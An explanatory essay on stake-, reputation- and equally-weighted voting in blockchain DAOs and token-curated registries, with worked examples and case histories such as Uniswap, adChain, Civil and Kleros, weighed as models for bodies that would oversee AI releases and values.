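# Reputation-weighted voting in decentralized networks as a model for AI oversight bodies

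## What weighted voting is and which AI decisions it might make

In weighted voting, some people's votes count for more than others'. Companies have long used it, usually giving shareholders one vote for each share. Over roughly the last decade, online networks that manage software and money have adopted it too. Some have tried reputation-weighted voting, in which members gain votes through a record of useful work or accurate judgment rather than through wealth. Some people now suggest that bodies overseeing artificial intelligence could use these methods to decide whether a new model is safe to release or how it should behave. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* and found that AI companies had explored community control over their models' values but had not put it into practice. Most of the evidence therefore comes from networks that vote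 on other matters.

### Blockchains, tokens and DAOs

A blockchain is a shared record, typically of payments, that many computers keep in common. Each computer checks new entries against fixed rules and accepts only valid ones, so the participants agree on a single history without a bank or other central record-keeper. The best-known example is Bitcoin, which dates from 2008. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) explains that Bitcoin users pay one another from pseudonymous addresses rather than accounts tied to verified identities. Nobody checks who controls an address or how many addresses one person has.

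Later blockchains, especially Ethereum, also store and run programs called smart contracts. A smart contract can hold money and pay it out under set conditions, and it can count votes and act on the result. The votes usually come from tokens, which are transferable digital units recorded on a blockchain. People buy and sell tokens as they do shares, and many carry voting rights.

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that governs money or software by voting, with programs on a blockchain recording the votes or carrying out the results. Despite the name, DAOs often rely on ordinary companies and foundations for much of the work, as Han, Lee and Li (2025) point out in *A Review of DAO Governance*. Their example is Uniswap, a large token exchange that runs on smart contracts. A company, Uniswap Labs, developed major updates to the exchange that the Uniswap DAO neither proposed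 nor voted on.

### One proposal from start to finish

Uniswap also provides an example of a vote that did go through the DAO. Traders on the exchange pay a fee, and until late 2025 the whole fee went to the people who supply the tokens for trading. In November 2025 Uniswap's founder, Hayden Adams, and two colleagues proposed to divert part of it. *UNIfication Proposal* (Adams, Ng and Walsh, 2025) would reduce the suppliers' fee in one older part of the exchange from 0.3% of each trade to 0.25%. The remaining 0.05% would go into a mechanism that "burns" UNI, Uniswap's voting token, by sending it to an address from which nobody can spend it. The plan would also burn 100 million UNI from the DAO's treasury at once.

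Uniswap's *Governance Process* describes the three stages such a proposal had to pass through as of April 2026. The proposer first posts a draft on a public forum and allows at least seven days for comments. A five-day poll follows on Snapshot, a website where voting is free and non-binding, and the draft advances only if holders of at least 10 million UNI support it. The proposer then submits the code to the blockchain, which requires the backing of 1 million UNI. Few people own that much, so a proposer may need the help of a delegate, someone who casts votes that other holders have lent them. After a two-day wait, voting opens for seven days, and the proposal needs 40 million UNI in favor. If it passes, the code is held for two more days in a "timelock", after which anyone can run it. Han and colleagues describe this delay as a safeguard that gives developers time to react to a malicious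 proposal.

The binding vote on Adams's plan ran from 19 to 25 December 2025. The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025) put the tally at more than 125 million tokens in favor and 742 against, which doesn't show how many people voted. The Defiant's *UNI Falls After Uniswap Labs Burns 100 Million Tokens* reported that the 100 million tokens were gone by 27 December. The burn took one line of code and didn't need any official's approval.

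A smart contract could not carry out other parts of the same proposal. Uniswap Labs undertook to stop charging fees on its own website and to take over most of the staff of a sister foundation, and the DAO relied on an ordinary written services agreement to bind the company to this. Many DAOs rely on trust for the whole process. They vote off the blockchain and leave a core team, or a few people who jointly hold the keys to the treasury, to carry out the result, and those people can refuse. A vote about an AI model would also mostly depend on people to carry it out, because the model runs on its developer's computers and, as Allen and colleagues note, a vote on a blockchain does not change anything there by itself.

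### The same vote under three weightings

Under any weighted system, each voter has a weight, and an option's total is the sum of the weights of the people who chose it. The systems differ in where the weights come from:

- Equal weighting gives one vote to each verified person.
- Stake weighting gives votes in proportion to the tokens a person holds or locks up.
- Reputation weighting gives votes in proportion to a score that a person has earned by past work or accuracy and cannot sell or give away.

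Suppose five people must decide whether to release a new piece of software now, test it further or withdraw it. The option with the highest vote total wins.

| Voter | Choice | Tokens | Reputation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release now | 55 | 12 |
| B | Test further | 15 | 13 |
| C | Test further | 10 | 15 |
| D | Test further | 5 | 15 |
| E | Withdraw | 15 | 45 |

With equal votes, further testing wins by three to one to one. With stake weighting, immediate release wins because A's 55 tokens beat the 30 held by B, C and D together and E's 15. With reputation weighting, the software stays off the market because E's score of 45 beats the combined 43 of the three who wanted more tests. The votes were the same in all three counts, so the choice of weights decided the outcome. The table doesn't show which outcome was right, which depends on whether A's money or E's record goes along with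 better judgment about this software.

### Why open networks weight votes at all

Equal voting is hard to use in an open network because opening an account is free or nearly free. If every account had a vote, one person could open enough accounts to outvote everyone else. Gaining influence by posing as many people is called a Sybil attack.

In *The Sybil Attack*, which introduced the term, Douceur argued that no large network can reliably tell one person with many identities from many people unless a trusted authority verifies who they are. One alternative Douceur considered is to make each account solve a hard computing puzzle, but a participant with ten times the computing power of the weakest member can then pass as ten members. Another is to have members vouch for newcomers, but if admission requires, for example, five members to vouch, then five colluding members can admit as many invented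 people as they like.

A better voting rule would do little to make up for this. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified the rules that treat all options alike, never penalize anyone for voting, and leave a voter with nothing to gain from extra accounts when those accounts are free. With two options, the best such rule picks the option that every voter supports, if there is one, and otherwise tosses a coin. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, point out that this rule still tosses a coin when the vote is 100 to 1.

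Better voting rules are possible when extra accounts cost something. In Wagman and Conitzer's model, a voter values winning at 1 and pays *c* for each vote beyond the first. When both options have some support, the best rule lets the leading option win with probability ½ + *c* × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1. If *c* is 0.15, an option that leads by one vote wins 65% of the time, and one that leads by four always wins. Each extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most *c*, so casting extra votes never gains a voter more than it costs. Near-ties are rare in a large electorate, so the rule almost always agrees with the true majority.

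The result assumes that cheats act alone. If they can share the cost of extra votes, the rule has to become much less responsive, and with *c* at 0.1 and a large, fairly evenly divided electorate, it goes against the majority at least 40% of the time. The result also depends on the value of winning, because *c* measures the cost of an account relative to that value. If an account costs $10 and a favorable decision is worth $1 million to one of the voters, *c* is 0.00001, and a lead of a thousand votes raises the leading side's chance of winning only from 50% to 51%. A decision about releasing a commercial AI model could easily be worth more than $1 million to its developer.

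To stop people from gaining votes by opening extra accounts, a network can either verify its members' identities, which requires an authority that everyone trusts, or tie votes to something people cannot create at will. Most DAOs do the latter and count tokens. Splitting tokens among accounts then gains the holder no extra votes. If A spreads 55 tokens over 55 accounts, each account has a weight of 1 and the total is still 55. In general, someone with *t* of the *T* tokens in existence has a share *t/T* of the votes, however they divide their tokens among accounts.

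Few other rules have this property. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) studied how a blockchain should divide rewards among the computers that maintain it, which involves the same arithmetic. They proved that, for participants who care only about their average reward, strict proportion is the only rule that hands out the full amount, treats all accounts alike and leaves nothing to gain from splitting or pooling. Rewards proportional to the square of a contribution encourage people to pool, while rewards proportional to its square root encourage them to split. Some DAOs use a square-root rule, called quadratic voting, to limit the influence of their largest members. It would cut A's weight from 55 to about 7.4. But if A spread the tokens over 55 accounts, their total weight would return to 55, so quadratic voting needs identity checks as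 much as equal voting does.

When votes are weighted by reputation, a person can't gain voting power just by opening more accounts, as long as each new account starts with a score of zero. If the network gives newcomers a few points, each extra account adds to that person's voting power.

Counting tokens stops people from faking votes, but they can still buy votes because the tokens are for sale. Allen and colleagues describe the system as inherently plutocratic, since power is concentrated where wealth is.

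### Competence and capture

Any of these systems would need to be competent and resist capture before it could sensibly oversee anything. Competence is the probability that a voter, or a group, gives the correct answer. Capture is control of a body's decisions by a party with a private interest in them. Han and colleagues write that capture happens in a DAO when someone acquires enough votes, or influences enough voters, to force through proposals that serve their own interests.

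Competence and freedom from capture are separate properties, and a body can have one without the other. If developers controlled a panel that reviewed ninety-five safe AI models and five dangerous ones, and it approved them all, it would be right 95% of the time. That is a high score for competence, but the panel would have approved all five of the models it was needed to stop. A thousand citizens drawn by lot would be far harder to control, but they might do little better than guess on a technical question, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

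Whether an interest counts as private depends on the body's purpose. The Uniswap vote took part of the trading fees from the people who supply tokens for trading and used the money to make UNI scarcer, which tends to benefit the UNI holders who were voting. Suppliers had a say only to the extent that they held UNI. This is ordinary business for an exchange run by its token holders, but it would clearly be capture if a body meant to protect the public did the same.

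### Two jobs for an AI oversight body

"Overseeing AI" covers at least two kinds of work, and a voting system might suit one and not the other.

One job for an oversight body is judging facts and risks. The central question is whether a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, is safe to release. Developers and outside evaluators now handle that question between them. Such questions may have a ground truth, a correct answer that becomes known independently of the vote, but it may become known late or never. If the body approves a model and someone uses it to cause a disaster, the mistake is obvious. If nothing happens, the body may have judged well or been lucky, since a model with a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster will usually cause none. If the body blocks the release, nobody finds out what the model would have done. Narrower questions are easier to score.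 For example, a network could score its members on whether they correctly predicted if outside testers would break a model's safeguards within thirty days, because the answer would be known by day thirty-one.

The other job is value specification, or deciding which values and rules of conduct an AI model should follow. Examples include whether it should help an adult do something legal but dangerous, and how it should handle a religious dispute. No later event will show that one answer was correct, so a record of accuracy on such questions is hard to define. The test of competence is therefore hard to apply, but the test of capture still applies in full, because companies, governments and movements all have reasons to want a model that favors their side.

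Real decisions often mix questions of fact and value. Allen and colleagues sort the choices that go into building a model by how well they suit community control. They leave the details of a network's architecture to engineers and think the choice of values could suit community control well. Evaluation falls in between, since choosing which dangers to test for and what result a model must reach before release takes both technical knowledge and a view about what matters. Deciding whether a model is safe likewise requires a factual estimate of how likely it is to cause harm and a value judgment about how much risk the public should bear.

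### Four positions

People disagree over who should hold the votes and whether voting is the right tool. Supporters of stake weighting argue that people with money at risk will decide carefully. They have built systems on that idea, such as token-curated registries, where token holders vote to accept or remove entries on a list. Supporters of reputation weighting want influence to depend on a record of good work or judgment, which nobody can buy. Researchers in peer prediction would pay people for honest reports and, where there is no ground truth, set the payment by comparing each person's report with other people's. Others distrust weights of any kind and would either give every verified person one vote or leave the decision to appointed judges.

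## The case for weighting votes by stake

Supporters of stake weighting argue that people who will lose money if a group decides badly have a reason to study the question, and that people who will lose more have a stronger reason. They conclude that those with the most at stake should have the most votes. Mike Goldin's *Token-Curated Registries 1.0* (2017) turns this argument into a complete set of rules for a list that token holders control by vote. Goldin also helped design one of the first of these registries. His running example is a list of colleges whose graduates, on average, get out of debt within ten years.

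### Why a token holder would take care

Students want a list of good colleges to be accurate, colleges want to be on it, and the token holders who decide which colleges to list want the price of their tokens to rise. A college must put down a deposit in the list's own token to apply, so demand for places is also demand for tokens. Colleges will want a place only if students consult the list, and students will consult it only if they trust it. Token holders who let in bad colleges therefore reduce the value of their own tokens, so in Goldin's account they have a reason to keep those colleges out even if they don't care about colleges.

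The argument depends on the registry having its own token. If colleges paid their deposits in Bitcoin, the quality of the list would not affect Bitcoin's price, and voters would do best by rejecting every applicant and splitting the deposits. Holders of the registry's own token are also tempted to do this, but they would lose money because the list would soon be empty, colleges would stop applying, and the token would lose its value.

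Suppose all the tokens together are worth $1 million and one bad entry would reduce that by 1%, or $10,000. Someone with a tenth of the tokens would lose $1,000 and might sensibly spend a day checking the college, but someone with a ten-thousandth would lose only $1, which would not justify the work. Goldin wanted voting power to reflect this difference because the largest holders are "most incentivized to exercise the greatest diligence".

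Diligent voters may still lack knowledge, and Goldin relied on the market to correct this. If someone thinks they can run the list better than its current voters, they can buy tokens, improve the list and sell at a profit. In a market that works well, tokens and their votes should gradually move to the people who judge best.

Voters, however, are motivated by what they themselves could lose. A student who picks a college because of a wrong entry may lose far more than any token holder, but can't vote without owning tokens. The student's loss affects voters only if other people hear about it and stop trusting the list, which reduces demand for tokens. In Goldin's example that could take ten years, and by then the holders who let the college in may have sold their tokens.

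### From deposit to payout

An application goes through up to five steps:

1. The college locks up a minimum deposit, which stays locked for as long as the college is on the list.
2. For a set period, anyone can challenge the application by locking up an equal deposit. If nobody does, the college joins the list without a vote.
3. If someone does, token holders vote in secret. Each sends the blockchain a scrambled version of their vote, which nobody else can read but which the voter can't later change.
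4. Voters then reveal their votes, and a smart contract adds up the tokens on each side. Tokens whose holders did not vote, or did not reveal their vote, don't count.
5. The losing party forfeits its deposit. The winning party receives a fixed share of it, and the voters on the winning side divide the rest in proportion to their tokens.

The secrecy keeps early votes from swaying later ones. The two deposits have to be equal because voters would otherwise have a reason to rule against whoever deposited more. Token holders can also challenge a college already on the list, for example if it uses its listing to raise tuition.

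Suppose a college and a challenger each deposit 100 tokens, and the winner receives half of the loser's deposit. Holders of 1,000 tokens vote to reject the college, and a holder of 600 tokens votes to admit it. The college loses its deposit, with 50 tokens going to the challenger and 50 to the voters who rejected it.

| Participant | Tokens voted | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| College | – | −100 |
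| Challenger | – | +50 |
| Voter F, reject | 600 | +30 |
| Voter G, reject | 300 | +15 |
| Voter H, reject | 100 | +5 |
| Voter J, admit | 600 | 0 |

The challenger risked 100 tokens to gain 50 and so, as Goldin points out, needed a two-in-three chance of winning to break even. A challenger with a 60% chance would lose 10 tokens on average. A college that is probably bad can therefore get onto the list unopposed, unless someone owns so many tokens that protecting their price makes a challenge worthwhile. If the winning party received 80% of the deposit, the break-even chance would fall to about 56%, but the voters would have only 20 tokens to share.

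Voter J voted with the minority and lost nothing. The smart contract can't check whether the college was bad, so F, G and H earned their tokens for agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority was right.

### The weaknesses Goldin conceded

Goldin expected that only a minority of tokens would take part in most votes. Someone who never votes gains as much from a good list as someone who studies every application, and saves the effort. In *Enhancing Engagement in Token-Curated Registries via an Inflationary Mechanism*, Wang and Krishnamachari (2018) proposed giving new tokens to everyone who votes, which reduces the value of the tokens absentees hold. They simulated 100 voters judging 50 entries, and regular voters ended up richer than absentees. But when each vote increased a voter's tokens by 5%, poorly informed people who voted often finished ahead of well-informed people who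 seldom voted. The scheme rewarded turnout more than judgment, and in a registry that weights votes by tokens, those poorly informed people would also have gained voting power.

Low turnout also makes a hostile purchase cheaper. If holders of only 20% of the tokens vote, someone can outvote them by buying slightly more than 20% from non-voters. Goldin thought a business losing customers to a free registry might do this to fill the list with rubbish. The remaining holders could then move to a copy of the registry that leaves out the attacker's tokens, and Goldin hoped the prospect of such a loss would deter attackers.

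Voters who do turn up may not look at the evidence. Since they lose nothing by voting wrongly, they can vote at random and still collect a reward whenever they are on the winning side. Goldin considered this fairly harmless. If people with 900 tokens vote at random and split evenly, careful voters with another 100 tokens decide the result. Voters do more harm if they get into the habit of voting the same way because they expect everyone else to. If all 900 tokens go to "reject", the careful voters' 100 can't change the result.

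Voters are most tempted to follow the expected majority when the truth is hard to find. In *Token-Curated Registries, the Uses and Exploits*, Entriken argues that if research costs enough, following the majority pays better than doing the research, and a small block of votes can then steer everyone else. Marginal Revolution's *Can Token Curated Registries Actually Work?* (2018), by an economist who had advised a startup on such designs, likewise warns that voters may settle on something other than the truth, especially when the truth is costly to discover. Voters can go wrong even when everyone knows how good a candidate is, a case Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari modeled in *Token Curated Registries* (2018). Voters in their model always accepted a very good candidate, but middling candidates had more than one stable outcome, so voters might reject one because each expected the others to.

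Only the holders' long-term interest in the token price works against these habits, and Goldin did not know whether it would be strong enough. If some holders sought quick rewards and others sought long-term gains, he wrote, the resulting lists might be "worse than those which can be centrally curated".

### Do token weights make a group more accurate?

*Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing* (Tsoukalas and Falk, 2020) tests the argument with a mathematical model. A product has a true quality, *q*, that nobody can observe. Voters start with the same expectation of *q*, and each then receives a private signal equal to *q* plus a random error. Some voters' errors tend to be smaller than others'. Voter *i* holds a share *τᵢ* of the tokens and votes by submitting a number, *vᵢ*. The group's estimate is the token-weighted average, *τ₁v₁* + *τ₂v₂* + … + *τₙvₙ*. The closer the estimate is to *q*, the more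 the tokens are worth, and voter *i* receives a share *τᵢ* of that value.

These conditions favor stake weighting because everyone benefits from accuracy and nobody has a private reason to want a wrong answer. Even so, the group loses accuracy if members simply report what they believe.

A sensible voter who knows that their signal may be wrong reports a number somewhere between the signal and the starting expectation. When everyone does this, the average stays too close to the starting expectation, even if the signals together give strong evidence that it was wrong. This happens even without token weights. Token weights add a second problem, because voters' random errors tend to cancel out less well when one voter's error makes up most of the total.

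Suppose the five voters from the earlier example, with 55, 15, 10, 5 and 15 tokens, are scoring a piece of software out of 100. Each expects a score of about 50, give or take 10 points, and receives a signal accurate to about 10 points. Tsoukalas and Falk's formulas give a typical error of 5.8 points for honest votes weighted by tokens and 5.5 for honest votes weighted equally. Combining all five signals in the best way would reduce the error to 4.1. Most of the loss in this case comes from the caution of honest voters, and the token weights add a little more.

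Voters can repair the damage by reporting numbers they don't believe. Suppose A, with 55 tokens, and D, with 5, both receive a signal of 60, and each believes the score is about 55. To give both signals their proper influence on the result, A would have to report 53 and D would have to report 83. If all five voters adjust their votes this way, the token weights cancel out and the group reaches the best possible estimate. Equal weights would give the same result, because voters would adjust to those instead. But Tsoukalas and Falk proved that even one honest voter prevents the group from reaching the best estimate. The adjustment also requires voters to know how reliable everyone else's signals are.

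When voters report honestly and are equally well informed, equal weights always do at least as well as token weights, and their advantage grows as the tokens become more unequally divided. When some voters know more than others, token weights can help. Tsoukalas and Falk give an example with two voters whose signals have typical errors of 1 and 1.5. Token weighting is more accurate if the better-informed voter holds between half and about 90% of the tokens. Above that share, the group makes too little use of what the other voter knows. Token weighting is more accurate for only about 40% of all possible divisions of the tokens, and the average shortfall from the best possible accuracy is about a third smaller with equal votes.

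That average treats every division of the tokens as equally likely, which assumes that wealth and knowledge are unrelated. Goldin would reject this assumption, because the market is supposed to move tokens to the people with the best judgment, and Tsoukalas and Falk left trading out of their model. Their result shows that the case for stake weighting needs evidence that large holders both know more and have more to lose, but it does not refute stake weighting.

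### Would large holders work as hard without the extra votes?

Goldin's main claim was about effort, so Tsoukalas and Falk extended the model to let voters work to get better information before they vote. As Goldin predicted, voters with more tokens made more effort, but they did so because they owned more of the value that an accurate estimate creates, not because they had more votes. If everyone had an equal vote and token ownership stayed the same, each person would make the same effort.

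Everyone also made less effort than was best for the group. Suppose $100 worth of checking would raise the total value of the tokens by $1,000. A voter with 5% of the tokens would pay the full $100 but gain only $50, so they wouldn't do the checking. This problem is smallest when equally informed voters hold equal numbers of tokens. If some voters start out better informed, the group does best when those voters hold more. In a simplified version of the model, a voter's ideal holding is proportional to the cube of their precision (one divided by the variance of their errors), so a voter with twice the precision should hold eight times as many tokens.

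The finding about effort depends on voters being able to adjust their votes. In the model they choose any number on a continuous scale, so someone whose vote counts for little can exaggerate to compensate. In a registry they can only vote yes or no, and Tsoukalas and Falk say their model is less suited to such decisions. Someone who owned 55% of the tokens but had only one of a thousand equal votes would almost never change the outcome, so they would have little reason to study the question, however much they stood to lose. Giving large holders heavier votes could well make them more careful in that case, as Goldin claimed.

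Tsoukalas and Falk also assume that the token's value rises and falls with the accuracy of the group's decisions. They set aside speculation and liquidity, which can also affect its price. Goldin's argument needs the same assumption, because voters whose tokens gain or lose value for unrelated reasons have little to gain from judging well.

### What happened to the registries

*Token Curated Registries* (Jain and Applebaum, 2018), a report for the investment firm Multicoin Capital, describes a few registries running on Ethereum by September 2018 and more than a dozen projects considering one. None had yet reached a meaningful scale. Later failures could have happened because voters judged badly or because too few people wanted the list or the token. Only bad judgment would count directly against the claim that people with money at stake judge carefully.

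#### adChain

adChain was the registry that Goldin had helped design. It listed websites with genuine human visitors, so that advertisers could avoid paying for fake traffic. The company behind it, MetaX, described it as the first token-curated registry on public Ethereum, as MarTech's *MetaX launches a blockchain-based whitelist of websites* reported. Its rules followed Goldin's closely. Gutierrez (2018), in *adChain Registry*, describes the same matching deposits, secret token-weighted vote and rewards for the winning side.

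MetaX soon gave up on the idea. About two years after the boom in such projects, it was selling auditing tools that relied less on blockchain, and its website no longer mentioned the technology, according to Blockcast's *2 Years Ago, Blockchain Was Hyped as a World Changer*. MetaX's founder, Ken Brook, said potential customers had grown numb to blockchain sales pitches.

That failure came from a lack of demand. There are no good data on how well adChain's voters judged sites. Gutierrez and the trade press don't report how many sites applied, how many were challenged, how many holders voted or how many fraudulent sites were accepted. The votes were recorded on a public blockchain, so a researcher could probably still count the applications and the turnout. To find the voters' mistakes, the researcher would also need to know which sites had real visitors in 2018.

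#### Civil

Civil, a network of news sites, required newsrooms that wanted to join to own its token, CVL, and accept a written code of ethics. Token holders could then challenge newsrooms that broke the code. Poynter (2020) describes a Civil Council, for which the organizers recruited nine experienced digital journalists. The council could overturn the token holders' decisions on appeal, and the token holders could overrule the council only by a supermajority. MEDLab's *Civil*, a short history of the project, compares the council to a supreme court and notes that anyone who staked tokens on a challenge was in effect betting that the council would agree.

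The project depended on selling CVL to the public, and the sale in September and October 2018 raised less than $2 million of its $8 million goal. Cryptocurrency prices had fallen, and buying the token was complicated. In *How Civil Didn't Save Journalism* (Hobbs, 2020), one founder said that ordinary readers had never found an easy way to start spending money on the platform. Civil launched the token again in March 2019, after nearly 100 newsrooms had taken part (CoinDesk, 2019). But Civil still depended on its main investor, the blockchain company ConsenSys, which was laying off staff. Civil shut down in June 2020.

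A holder's stake can shrink for reasons unrelated to the quality of a list. CVL's price fell 97%, from $0.23 in March 2019 to about $0.006 in May 2020. Someone with 100,000 tokens went from having $23,000 at risk to having $600, and so had little left to lose from a bad decision. Nothing in Hobbs's account suggests that bad decisions about newsrooms caused the fall, and careful voting could hardly have prevented it.

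There is little evidence of how well Civil judged sites. Poynter reports that it rejected some for being too commercial or disguised advocacy groups, which suggests that the screening had some effect. Poynter doesn't say how many sites were rejected, whether the token holders or the council rejected them, or how many unsuitable sites got in. Even a good record would be hard to credit to stake weighting, because voters knew that a panel of journalists could overturn their decisions.

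#### Kleros Curate

Kleros Curate is still running and has had much more use. Kleros is an online court that settles disputes for other services, and Curate uses it to settle challenges to entries on lists. Stake works differently here. *Accord* (2026), a proposal for a similar court, explains that Kleros draws a small jury for each dispute, and that people who lock up more of its token, PNK, are proportionally more likely to be selected. Jurors who vote with the majority earn fees and receive tokens taken from those who don't. This penalty, called slashing, makes random voting costly in a way that Goldin's rules did not. It also gives jurors a stronger reason to guess how the others will vote.

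*Project Update 2026* (Kleros, 2026) reports more than 16,000 submissions to Curate and 508 disputes in the court that handles them, including 235 in 2025. Its four largest public lists, which identify the owners of blockchain addresses and similar details, covered more than 200,000 addresses. There is clearly demand for these lists, although Kleros supports it with rewards, listed in a development update as 100,000 PNK for each list under a formula that took effect in February (Kleros, 2026).

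If the two counts cover the same lists and period, about 3% of submissions led to a dispute. That could mean nearly all the entries were good, or that few people were checking. The development update gives some reason to worry that few were. The original version of Curate returns the deposit once an entry is accepted, which Kleros acknowledges removes the incentive to keep following the rules. A newer version, launched in January 2026, locks the deposit for as long as the entry stands, as Goldin recommended in 2017.

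Kleros's figures don't include turnout, the share of challenges that succeeded or the number of wrong entries. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* noted in 2020 that no empirical study of Kleros's error rate existed, so nobody could say whether its jurors were reaching the right answer or just agreeing with each other. Kleros has since compared AI models' decisions on past cases with those of its jurors, but agreement between the two would not prove that either was right. An audit of Curate's entries would be more informative, though nobody appears to have published one. Many entries state plain facts, such as which project owns a blockchain address, so an outsider could check a random sample of a few hundred accepted entries against the projects' own records.

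## The case for weighting votes by earned reputation

A token balance shows how much a voter could lose from a bad decision, but not how often that voter is right. Supporters of reputation weighting would rather base a vote's weight on the voter's record. Some mainly want fairness. Znidar and Kolonin (2026), in *Extending Liquid Rank Toward Multi-Source Reputation Aggregation*, object that token voting leaves a network's developers, users and maintainers with too little say. Others want better decisions, and they can cite a theorem that gives the best weight for each voter when the group knows how accurate its members are.

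### The best weights when competence is known

Suppose a group has to answer a yes-or-no question and knows each voter's competence, *p*, which is the probability that the voter answers correctly. Suppose also that voters make mistakes independently, both answers are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and a wrong "yes" is as bad as a wrong "no". *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) show that the group is then right most often if each vote has a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

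The proof takes a few lines. If "yes" is correct, a voter with competence *p* votes yes with probability *p*. If "no" is correct, the same voter votes yes with probability 1 − *p*. By Bayes' rule, a yes vote therefore multiplies the odds that "yes" is correct by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a no vote divides them by the same number. The odds start at 1 to 1. Independence allows the group to multiply in every vote this way, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

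log(odds that "yes" is correct) = total weight of the yes voters − total weight of the no voters

"Yes" is the more probable answer whenever its side has more weight, and no rule can beat choosing the more probable answer every time.

| Competence | Odds of being right | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
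| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

A voter who is right only half the time gets no weight, a point that *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) applies to voting in DAOs. A voter who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other side. Each voter's weight depends only on their own competence, which Shapley and Grofman found counterintuitive. This is convenient for a network because nobody's weight needs to change when other members join or leave.

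If a group has one expert who is right 90% of the time and four other voters who are each right 60% of the time, the expert has a weight of 2.20 and the others have 1.62 between them. The expert therefore decides every question, and the group is right 90% of the time. With equal votes, the group is right if the expert and at least two others are right, or if the expert is wrong and at least three others are right. The probability is 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475, or about 79%. But if the group mistakes one of the other voters for the expert and gives that person the deciding weight, it is right only 60% of the time.

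Compared with equal votes, good weights therefore gain this group 11 percentage points, and bad weights lose it 19. If the group gives one person the dominant weight, it must pick the real expert at least 62% of the time to do better than equal voting.

Weaker voters can still be useful. Shapley and Grofman consider a group with two experts who are each right 90% of the time and three voters who are each right 60% of the time. An equal vote is right 87.7% of the time, less often than one expert alone, but the best weights raise this to 92.7%. With those weights, the two experts decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three breaks the tie when they don't. Many sets of weights produce this rule, including 0.32 and 0.20 for the experts and 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15 for the rest, so the group needs only a rough idea of who is better.

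In a large group, some error in the weights may also do little harm. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) models each voter's weight as a function of competence plus a random error, and concludes that even these weights can make voting work in almost any electorate too incompetent for ordinary majority rule. Random errors tend to cancel out across many voters, but errors that consistently favor popular or well-connected people would not.

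When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the weights stay the same but the winning side needs a bigger lead. If wrongly approving a product does ten times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, the group should approve only at odds above 10 to 1, which means a lead of more than log 10, or 2.30. The expert in the one-expert group could then no longer win approval alone and would need three of the other four to agree.

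### How networks estimate who is good

The theorem assumes that each voter's competence is known. Shapley and Grofman suggested estimating it from a track record of predictions or, if there is no such record, from the voters' assessments of one another. Online networks have tried versions of both methods.

#### Scores granted by vote

In the simplest method, members vote on who deserves reputation, as they do on DAOstack, a platform for running DAOs. This score measures what other members think of someone's work. It lasts until they vote to remove it, unless the rules make it fade.

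*Towards Group Learning* (2022) models score-granting by fallible judges. A judge who is right with probability *q* perceives a voter of competence *p* as having competence *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). To judges at 0.6, the expert at 0.9 looks like 0.58, and each of the other four voters at 0.6 looks like 0.52. The gap shrinks, but log-odds weights based on these figures would still let the expert narrowly outvote the other four. Judges at 0.45 would perceive the expert as 0.46 and the others as 0.49, and so would rank the expert last.

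Those judges are at least trying to be accurate, but members who want power can inflate one another's scores. If votes to grant reputation are themselves weighted by reputation, a bare majority can entrench itself. Suppose a faction holds 51 of 100 points and awards itself 10 new points a month. After ten months it has 151 of 200, or about 75%, without having done anything useful.

#### Scores from settled questions

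When the correct answer later becomes known, a network can score its members on how often they were right, as forecasting tournaments do. Members can also report probabilities. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture notes (Loiseau, 2016), presents the Brier rule, under which someone who gives an event a probability *r* scores 1 − (1 − *r*)² if it happens and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. This rule gives members the highest expected score when they report what they believe. For example, a person who believes the chance is 70% expects to score 0.79 by reporting 70%, but only 0.70 by claiming to be certain.

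This comes closest to what the theorem requires, but it takes a long record to tell skill from luck. Among 100 voters with a competence of 0.6, about five will get at least nine out of ten questions right by chance and look like experts. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that Nitzan and Paroush's result doesn't cover competences that a group has to estimate from data. If the group puts the observed share of correct answers into the formula, a newcomer who has answered three out of three questions correctly has an estimated competence of 1 and an infinite weight. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record would lower the newcomer's estimate to 0.8 and the weight to 1.39.

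An accuracy score doesn't have to fade over time, though a network can count recent questions more heavily in case a member's skill changes. Members can inflate their scores by answering only easy questions. Someone can also manufacture a perfect record by using many accounts. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a person who submits a different set from each of 1,024 accounts will have one account that got everything right, and can then abandon the others.

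#### Ratings passed through other raters

A third approach gives more weight to ratings from people who are themselves well rated. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, proposes this for file-sharing networks, where some users passed off harmful files as genuine. Each user rates the users they have downloaded from, and the algorithm scales each user's ratings so that they add up to 1. A user's trust score is the sum of the ratings they receive, each multiplied by the rater's own score. Since every score depends on the others, the computers repeat the calculation until the scores settle. The score measures whether someone has supplied good files, which reflects conduct more than judgment. The basic version also gives old downloads as much weight as recent ones.

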